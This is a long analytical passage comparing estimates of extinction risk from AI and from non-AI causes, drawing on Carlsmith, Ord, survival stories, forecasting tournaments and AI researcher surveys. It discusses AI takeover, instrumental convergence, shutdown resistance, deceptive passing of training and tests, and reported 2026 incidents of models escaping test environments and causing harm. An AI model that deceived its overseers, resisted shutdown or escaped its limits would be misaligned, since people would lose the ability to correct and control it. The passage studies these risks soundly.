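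It is unclear whether anyone is still trying to build a mirror cell. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning told Ireland's magazine that they did not believe so, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, write that some laboratories have stated that goal. They argue that prevention has to come first, because containment may become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause extinction through a laboratory's carelessness, whereas in the RAND scenarios extinction is implausible unless somebody intends it.

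### Extreme climate change

According to the UN's climate panel, a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C. A concentration of 1,300 parts per million is a little over two doublings from the pre-industrial level of about 280, so it would probably cause 5.5 to 9°C of warming. Low-lying cloud layers could also break up at around this concentration and add a further 8°C, according to one model, though its makers stress the uncertainties. The total would then be roughly 14 to 17°C.

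Warming on that scale would be catastrophic, but the case that it would cause extinction is weak. Vermeer's team expected survivors to move to new habitats, at the poles if necessary. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill also consider the direct risk of extinction very low. Kemp and colleagues (2022) object that the worst cases remain "dangerously unexplored" and that climate change could make other threats worse. Their second point seems stronger to me, since famine and migration could make wars more likely even if heat alone didn't threaten the species.

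Deliberate heating would use industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Scientific American reports the team's estimate that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Of the three scenarios, the researchers called only this one "a true extinction threat", and isolated communities would have no protection from it. But it would be hard to carry out, because someone would have to want extinction, produce the chemicals on a huge scale and hide the production from the rest of the world.

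### Whether survivors would recover

Even a group of survivors large enough to repopulate the Earth could die out. The Sociable quotes the RAND researchers' warning that a reduced population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

The natural limits give a rough idea of the danger. If recovery took 1,000 years, the chance of natural extinction during that time would be about 1.1% at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 11% if the survivors were ten times as vulnerable as early humans. The risk could be much higher than this average in the first few years, because the survivors might face failed harvests or lingering disease, and many of them would lack foraging skills. The third step is therefore hard to estimate, but the long survival of small prehistoric populations is some reason to think that recovery is more likely than not.

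Catastrophes can also happen together, and when they do, separate estimates for each cause understate the total risk. When the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck, huge lava flows had already stressed the environment. The RAND researchers note that an engineered pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if someone also launched nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. But *Extinction of the human species* calls extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats combined.

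### The years before superintelligent AI

These causes could be more dangerous than AI for some time. Unfriendly AI cannot end the human era until someone builds a system capable of taking lasting control, whereas a nuclear war could begin this year. AI tools could also make some of these dangers arrive sooner. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful model could make it much faster to create a mirror bacterium. RAND assessed six global hazards and found that overall catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the coming decade.

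Nuclear war may well be the most likely way for billions of people to die in the next ten years, but it would probably not cause human extinction, because isolated populations would likely survive it. They would probably survive most pandemics too.

The chance that human-made extinction comes before superintelligent AI depends on how soon that AI arrives. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is a rate of about 1 in 2,950 a year. At the illustrative AI arrival rate of 1 in 50 a year used earlier, the pandemic would have about a 1 in 60 chance of coming first. If AI's rate were only 1 in 1,000 a year, that chance would be about 1 in 4. Natural extinction was a remote possibility at both AI rates, but human-made extinction is not remote at the slower one. If Ord's figure is ten times too high because isolated populations might survive, the chances fall to about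 1 in 600 and 1 in 31.

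## How the chances of unfriendly and friendly AI are estimated

The comparison between a pandemic and superintelligent AI treated the arrival of that AI as a single event, but the AI could be friendly or unfriendly. To estimate the split, forecasters break the path to unfriendly AI into conditional steps, as with human-made extinction:

chance of unfriendly AI = chance that people build superintelligent AI × chance that it has aims people would reject × chance that it gains control × chance that nobody reverses this

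Each factor is a judgement. People often call their overall figure "P(doom)", meaning their subjective probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it. "Doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, so two people's figures may refer to different events.

### Carlsmith's six premises

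Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked through a chain of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. The table shows how likely he thought each premise was to be true by 2070, assuming the premises above it are true.

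| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
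| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total the most. For the first, Carlsmith expected full control over an AI's objectives to be very hard, because developers search for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour and do not directly choose or understand those systems' objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and developers can limit its abilities and its surroundings. For the second, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the world could suffer that much damage and still regain control.

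Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in May 2022. Even certainty about the first premise, that such systems will be possible by 2070, would raise the product only to 7.9%, so he must have become more worried about a later step or about routes to catastrophe outside the chain. In late 2025 he still gave a double-digit chance that advanced AI would destroy or disempower humanity. He was about to join the AI company Anthropic, and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there.

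His estimates are very unstable. When he put low and high values into the 2021 chain, the resulting probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. The chain is more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a single figure. Its premises were specific enough for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, to assign their own probabilities to them, as *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes.

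### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approach the problem by asking how humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories", any one of which would be enough.

In the first scenario, a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The main reason to doubt this scenario is that AI has so far improved predictably with more computing power, and AI systems may soon speed up AI research.

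In the second story, which they call a cultural plateau, humanity bans the development of such AI. Governments would have to agree that the danger was real, give up the benefits and trust their rivals to do the same, possibly for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban. But a small accident is unlikely to persuade the whole world, and a large one is less likely. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor polluting machines in general. Safety work could also make a ban less likely by preventing the accident that would have led to it.

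The third story is alignment, in which powerful AI exists but has no reason to destroy humanity. An AI that cared only about pure mathematics, or one that left for deep space, would qualify, so the AI would not need to be morally perfect. However, most aims require scarce resources that people also want. An AI that ignored humans would also be useless to the company that made it, so the company would build another.

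In the last story, oversight, some powerful AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people can always detect and disable them in time. However, every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up. If the yearly risk were constant, it would have to be below about 1 in 58,000 to keep the total risk below 5% over 3,000 years.

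Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each of which assumes that the earlier stories have already failed. If every story has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Cappelen and colleagues give several other examples:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
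|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each story is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does, and the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is only about 2.9 times the pessimist's, although the paper applies the factor of 6,561 to survival. Someone who gives every story between a 5% and 25% chance of success gets a chance of destruction between 32% and 81%, although the paper gives 24% for the lower end.

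Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to get the risk below 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus happens. Powerful AI appears in the other 20% of cases, and alignment or oversight must succeed in at least 75% of those to keep the total risk at or below 5%. That does not require extreme confidence, but 80% is a generous estimate for plateaus that must last thousands of years. If their chance is only 50%, alignment or oversight must succeed in at least 90% of the remaining cases.

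The moderate optimist's 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5.1% measure different things, although the figures are close. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period to 2070, while the survival stories cover a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI, which counts here as non-AI extinction. They leave out an AI that governs humanity but lets people run their private lives, which would count here as unfriendly AI if people rejected its aims.

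### How the form of a chain affects the answer

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an estimate too low. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so each extra step lowers the total. Suppose six steps each have a true probability of 95%, which makes the final event 74% likely. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any step would get at most 26%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

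People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. By Carlsmith's fifth premise, AI systems have caused over $1 trillion of damage in a world where people failed to act on earlier warnings. A forecaster should estimate the chance of human defeat in that world, where people may be much less competent than in ours.

Carlsmith acknowledged both problems. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he already knew the answer from the longer version. Shorter arguments also have their own bias, since they can hide necessary steps.

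Carlsmith also acknowledged that the chain of premises gives a lower limit even for the type of catastrophe it covers. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity, without the strong incentives described in the second premise. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases, but called the adjustment unprincipled.

The survival stories allow higher estimates of survival than of destruction, because humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true. A forecaster who gives every story a probability between 10% and 90% can reach a 99.99% chance of survival but at most a 66% chance of destruction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that survival instead requires several things to go right together. If it depended on cautious developers, a sound method of alignment, reliable oversight and restraint by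 rivals, a 50% chance for each would give a 6.25% chance of survival. Giving each of the four survival stories a 50% chance would give a 6.25% chance of destruction. Soares put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%.

Each structure suits a different part of the problem. A permanent technical plateau would be enough on its own. Once powerful AI exists, Soares's version seems more accurate, because every system capable of taking over must be either safe or under control.

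The forecaster Eli Lifland raises a similar objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that Carlsmith's chain should estimate the chance that the world reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than the chance that the world avoids catastrophe. Humanity could reach 2070 unharmed but still be developing dangerous systems, so a catastrophe could happen later.

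The estimate also depends on whether the steps are linked. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to manage, and that alignment and oversight each fail 90% of the time if it is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy. Each then has an overall failure rate of 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 41%, because a failure of alignment is evidence that AI is hard to manage, which raises the chance that oversight also fails from 50% to 82%. With a 50% chance for each plateau, this raises the moderate optimist's risk of destruction from 6.25% to 10.25%.

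A change of method can move an estimate much more than new evidence does. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum post from 2026, uses a chain of eleven claims, any one of which would prevent doom if it were true. The chain gave a 37.5% chance of doom in 2025 and 42.2% a year later. In 2025 the writer cut the result to 3.38%, partly because earlier prophecies of doom had failed. In 2026 the writer dropped that adjustment and instead gave 60% weight to a superforecasters' figure of 0.88%, which produced 17.42%. The new method would have given 15.5% with the 2025 chain, so new evidence accounts for less than 2 of the 14 percentage points of increase.

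### Why friendly AI is not the remainder

The moderate optimist's calculation gives a 6.25% chance of destruction and at most a 12.5% chance of friendly AI. Of the 93.75% chance of survival, 50 percentage points come from the technical plateau and 25 from the ban, and those futures contain no superintelligent AI. Another 6.25 points come from oversight, in which people hold back AI systems that would destroy them if they could. Only the remaining 12.5 points, from alignment, could be friendly AI, and some of those cover AI systems that merely ignore people or keep them in something like a wildlife refuge.

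*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) separates the good outcomes in a similar way. Let p₁ be the chance of transformative AI, p₂ the chance that it takes over, and p₃ the chance that the AI in control is misaligned. Finally, p₄ is the chance that a well-aligned AI is nevertheless not corrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it. The chance of doom has two parts, one for each route:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

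If all four chances are 50%, the probability of doom is 18.75%. Transformative AI never arrives in 50% of cases and arrives without taking over in 25%. In the remaining 6.25%, which the paper calls "cornucopia", an aligned and corrigible AI is in control. Some of the 25% could also count as friendly AI, because an AI can serve people well without ruling them. Even so, friendly AI makes up less than half of the 81.25% without doom.

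Paul Christiano, a former head of language model alignment at OpenAI, published a more detailed split in 2023:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Humans keep control at first, but later AI systems built by AI take over | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in another way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
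| Total for an irreversibly damaged future | 46% |
| None of these | 54% |

The first two rows add up to Christiano's 22% for AI takeover and correspond roughly to unfriendly AI. The match is imperfect because he thinks a takeover might not lead to an objectively terrible future, and he expects most humans to die in only half of takeovers. The 15% for other kinds of ruin is a mixed outcome. So is the 9%, unless nobody survives, in which case it counts as non-AI extinction.

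Christiano's figures in the table leave at most a 54% chance of friendly AI, not the 78% found by subtracting 22% from 100%. He may think the chance is lower still, because humanity could avoid ruining its future without a friendly AI having secured it. His 46% covers the first ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so it is not a forecast for any particular calendar year. Christiano warned that the numbers were rough guesses, and that on different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66% for the same question.

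### The case for default doom

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post about Carlsmith's work, objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident to the commenter. The objection is persuasive only to someone who already expects disaster unless something prevents it.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend that view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training rewards behaviour that looks good, and that many different aims could produce the same behaviour during training, so the AI may end up with a different aim from the one its developers wanted. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who can switch the AI off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A sufficiently capable AI would then have both a reason to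 take control and the ability to do it, even if it were not hostile to anyone.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, one of the book's online resources, says that the most likely result of rushing to build such an AI is that it uses up the Earth for its own purposes and wipes out humanity in the process. It does not claim complete certainty, and compares this warning to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, although a miracle cure is possible. The warning is also conditional on the world failing to stop the AI industry, so someone who agreed with it entirely but expected a ban could still give unfriendly AI a low probability.

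The comparison with poison assumes what the argument has to prove. We know which liquids are poisonous because people have drunk them, but nobody has yet built a superintelligent AI. A comparison with other species has a similar weakness. Some argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that a superintelligent AI would control the fate of humans for the same reason. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also could not influence how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI they build.

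The best reply to the main argument is that humanity may get many chances to correct its mistakes. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will misbehave first, and developers can withdraw them while governments write new rules. People have held back from other technologies, including human cloning. Many goals also give an AI little reason to seek power, because they are short tasks and taking over the world would be a slow and risky way to finish them.

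But an AI with long-term aims could behave well for years and seek power only once it was likely to succeed. Early failures would then help people identify clumsy systems but not the dangerous ones. Much of the disagreement between people who put the risk at 5% and those who put it at 95% is about whether the systems that could take over would first fail in ways that people notice.

This dispute includes the shutdown problem, which is the difficulty of making an AI that lets people switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the standard accounts of the problem support fears of catastrophe, and argues that a clearer account could undermine some traditional arguments for existential risk. It also finds that some technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make an AI safer but less useful. That gives a developer in a race a reason not to adopt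 them.

### The case that alignment is tractable

Developers may not need a perfect description of human values. AI systems have learned to draw convincing faces from examples, even though nobody could write down exact rules for what makes a picture look like a face. They might learn human values the same way. Small errors might not matter much either, since people disagree about values and many would still be content with a future that another decent person had chosen.

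Developers also have ordinary reasons to avoid dangerous systems, including pressure from customers and regulators and the threat of lawsuits. Carlsmith thinks strong training against visible attempts to gain power might remove much of the problem. A system could pass such training by pretending not to seek power, but only if it cared about what happened after its release, expected to benefit from being released, and avoided detection.

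The strongest reply is that an AI could know what people value without acting on it. It could predict human judgements perfectly and use this knowledge only to win approval. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a leading training method, in which people choose the better of two answers and developers adjust the model accordingly, can keep much more powerful systems safe. They mention a Google DeepMind list of almost 100 examples of alignment failures.

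Carlsmith similarly distinguishes AI systems that disobey their written instructions from systems that obey dangerously flawed instructions. He gives some weight to both dangers, but has more sympathy for the view that it is easy to write a rule against taking over the world and hard to build an AI that obeys its rules at all.

Some people hope that AI systems can do alignment research, so that progress in capabilities also speeds up progress in safety. Cappelen and colleagues reply that capabilities will sometimes be ahead of safety, and that enough of these periods could make destruction likely even if safety is ahead most of the time. People would also have to decide whether to trust research by systems whose own alignment is in doubt.

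The first of these replies is less convincing if the dangerous period is short. A friendly superintelligent AI could stop anyone from building an unfriendly one, as Yudkowsky's imagined Sysop would, and the yearly risk would then fall close to zero. Automated research would have to be reliable when AI first became able to take over, but it would not have to stay ahead for thousands of years.

### The case that superintelligence is far off

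Sceptics doubt that AI will become superintelligent soon, or at all. Intelligence may consist of many separate abilities that cannot all be increased together, so progress on individual tasks might never produce a superintelligent AI. Some sceptics think that larger language models will not learn to plan without a fundamentally new design. Developers may also run out of human writing to train models on, and models can learn badly from text produced by other models.

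A long delay would greatly reduce the risk before a fixed date. Lowering the probability of Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 20% would cut his estimate for 2070 from 5.1% to 1.6%. But a delay of a century makes little difference over thousands of years, and only a permanent barrier would count as a technical plateau.

Cappelen and colleagues also reply that disaster may not require superintelligence, because millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could threaten humanity if people put them in charge of weapons and much of the economy. Recent progress has also gone against the sceptics who expected AI to stall by now. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* cites large improvements in AI agents since mid-2025 and breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science, and predicts artificial general intelligence by 2040.

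Delaying AI gives researchers more time to solve alignment, which should make friendly AI more likely. But a delay also raises the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, will end the human era first.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Current AI systems do not always do what their developers intend. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and caused harm outside them, including in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* adds that some systems have taken actions that they themselves classed as wrong. The writer considers this fairly weak evidence against the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings better behaviour.

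The incidents are strong evidence that training can fail to produce the intended behaviour, but much weaker evidence that current models seek lasting control, because a system can break its limits just to complete its current task. None of the incidents came close to Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion of damage.

They also make it less likely that AI will go from harmless to lethal without warning. For this reason the same writer became more optimistic that humanity would respond in time, but still put the chance of identifying and stopping a misaligned AI at only 30%. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the US government to help slow progress across the industry. The second survival story requires accidents to build support for an enforceable ban. The statement is not such a ban, but it suggests that accidents can build support for one.

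Good behaviour by today's models would be only limited reassurance about later ones. A model too weak to take over can be safe to use even if its aims are slightly wrong, but a superintelligent successor with the same aims might not be.

The incidents give some support to Carlsmith's third premise, because they suggest that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones. But the premise also requires that the unsafe systems look attractive to use, and a developer that finds a problem in testing can hold the model back. Less cautious developers might release it anyway, and a more capable model might pass the tests by deception.

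How the incidents affect the overall estimate depends on how governments and companies respond. Suppose, for illustration, that recent progress raises Carlsmith's first two premises to 90% and 95%, and that the incidents raise the third from 40% to 50%. His estimate then doubles to about 10.6%. If the incidents also lead governments and companies to prepare so well that the fifth premise falls from 40% to 20%, the estimate falls back to about 5.3%.

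## What surveys and forecasters say about AI and other causes

Carlsmith's 5.1% and Christiano's 22% are estimates for AI alone. Comparing either with someone else's figure for pandemics would mix two people's definitions and levels of pessimism. A fairer comparison would use estimates from the same people, either for both AI and other causes or for both good and bad results of AI.

### Ord's table

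Ord made the best-known comparison of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated the chance that each cause would lead to an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Such a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

| Cause | Chance in the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
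| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

The causes other than AI add up to about 9%, so Ord thought AI only slightly more dangerous than everything else combined. But more than half of that 9% comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows. Without them, his estimate for AI is about 2.7 times the total for the rest. The comparison depends heavily on how much probability is assigned to dangers that nobody has described yet.

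Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could change the ratio of AI risk to all other risk from 1.1 to anywhere between about 0.1 and 10. He also assumed that humanity would respond to the dangers, and thought the total risk would be closer to 1 in 3 if it did not.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord described how the risks had changed since the book but did not publish a new table. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the highest emissions had become less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. The climate and nuclear revisions barely affect the comparison, because the original table put each risk at 1 in 1,000. Doubling the nuclear figure would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the non-AI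 total.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Other well-informed people might not agree with one author's table. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting, tested this by bringing together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts between June and October 2022. Karger and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

The participants estimated the chance of two events by 2100. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The table shows the median estimates. In the rows for a single cause, the experts are specialists in that cause.

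| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 4% | 8% |

Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but the superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe. This fits the earlier conclusion that a nuclear war could kill billions but would probably leave survivors.

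It matters a great deal which group's results are quoted. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as close to 3%, which is the experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about eight times lower.

AI's share of extinction risk depends on how it is calculated. Subtracting the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI from their 1% total leaves 0.62% for other causes, which makes AI less likely than the rest combined. But their medians for nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to 0.084%, and AI is about 4.5 times that. For the experts, AI is 1.0 times the other causes by the first method and 1.9 times by the second. The methods differ partly because the table omits some causes. Medians also do not add up as one person's probabilities should, because the middle person on one question may be far from the middle on another.

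#### Why the two groups did not converge

The participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and read other teams' arguments. They could win money for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. Even so, the superforecasters and the experts disagreed about AI almost as much at the end of the tournament as at the start.

The institute tried again with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that after eight weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups were much closer when they considered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of the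 disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI could become dangerous rather than whether it could.

#### How the early predictions turned out

Some of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers. In a 2025 follow-up, the institute looked at four AI benchmarks and found that the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For example, an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and the experts 8.6%.

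Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This is a reason to raise their estimates of AI risk, since people who expect weak AI in 2100 have little reason to fear it. But the experts' better record on benchmarks does not show that their 3% estimate is right. Predicting when AI will solve olympiad problems is a different skill from predicting whether it will kill everyone, and the follow-up found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

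The superforecasters have since changed their minds about the speed of AI progress, and on at least one question they now expect it to be faster than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey about when an AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

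### The expert panel in 2026

In a later survey, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about catastrophes in two imagined worlds with different rates of AI progress. In the slow world, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid world, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. As in the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of living people within five years.

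Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median chances of an AI-related catastrophe:

| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid world, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for causes other than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the risk for each expert separately, which avoids the problem with subtracting medians. The median share was 67% in the rapid world and roughly 30% in the slow one.

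If the 2% chance of an AI catastrophe in the slow world is 30% of the total risk, other causes contribute about 4.7 percentage points, nearly the same as in the rapid world. The experts apparently expected rapid progress to increase the danger from AI without greatly changing the danger from other causes. That is a little surprising, because better AI could increase other risks by helping people design pathogens, or reduce them by speeding up work on vaccines.

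The experts' written explanations suggest they disagreed about how to divide the causes. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Those who gave it a small share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. This report would count some of the panel's "AI-related" deaths as non-AI, as with the AI-designed pathogen.

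### The ratio of AI to other causes

The table below collects the comparable estimates. "Other causes" is the all-cause figure minus the AI figure, with two exceptions. For Ord, it is the sum of his estimates for each non-AI cause. For the panel's slow world, it is calculated from AI's 30% share.

| Forecaster | Event | AI | Other causes | Ratio of AI to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 9% | 1.1 |
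| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.62% | 0.6 |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 3% | 1.0 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% dead by 2100 | 2.13% | 6.92% | 0.3 |
| Experts, 2022 | Over 10% dead by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow AI progress | Over 10% dead by 2100 | 2% | 4.7% | 0.4 |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% dead by 2100 | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |

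Only the two extinction rows give the ratio of AI extinction to non-AI extinction directly. Ord's ratio also counts permanent dystopias. The ratios for catastrophe probably understate AI's share of extinction, because most wars and pandemics would leave many survivors, whereas an AI that had taken control could hunt down any survivors. The superforecasters' answers fit this, since their ratio is twice as high for extinction as for catastrophe.

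The ratio of AI risk to risk from other causes varies much less than the probabilities do. Ord's estimate of the chance of disaster from AI is 10%, about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but his ratio is 1.1 and theirs is 0.6. People who are more pessimistic about AI tend to be more pessimistic about other causes too. The people surveyed still disagree about whether AI is more likely than other causes to lead to disaster.

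### AI researchers on good and bad outcomes

None of these estimates measures how likely a good outcome is. The most useful evidence on that comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the fourth survey, held around 2024.

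One question concerns the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Respondents assume that such AI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity:

| Long-run effect | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2022 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing | 20% | 10% | 24% |
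| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 14% |

The medians add up to much less than 100%, so the means better represent the whole spread. In 2022, respondents on average gave the two good outcomes a combined 50% and the two bad ones a combined 31%. They rated an extremely good future about 1.7 times as likely as an extremely bad one.

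Many researchers were both hopeful and worried. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

An "extremely good" outcome doesn't require friendly AI, since human flourishing could grow rapidly with AI systems that never become superintelligent. The 24% also applies only if high-level machine intelligence is built. "Extremely bad" matches unfriendly AI slightly better, but it could include a war that people fought with AI weapons. The survey does show that researchers spread their probability widely.

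#### The extinction question

AI Impacts also asks directly about the chance of future AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in 2023, with a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. AI Impacts also combined the answers to three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

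The doubling of the median exaggerates the shift in opinion. People like round numbers, so many answers cluster at 5% and 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. The mean rose by about an eighth. The expected arrival of high-level machine intelligence changed more. In 2022 respondents gave it an even chance of arriving by 2059, in 2023 by 2047 and in 2024 by 2042.

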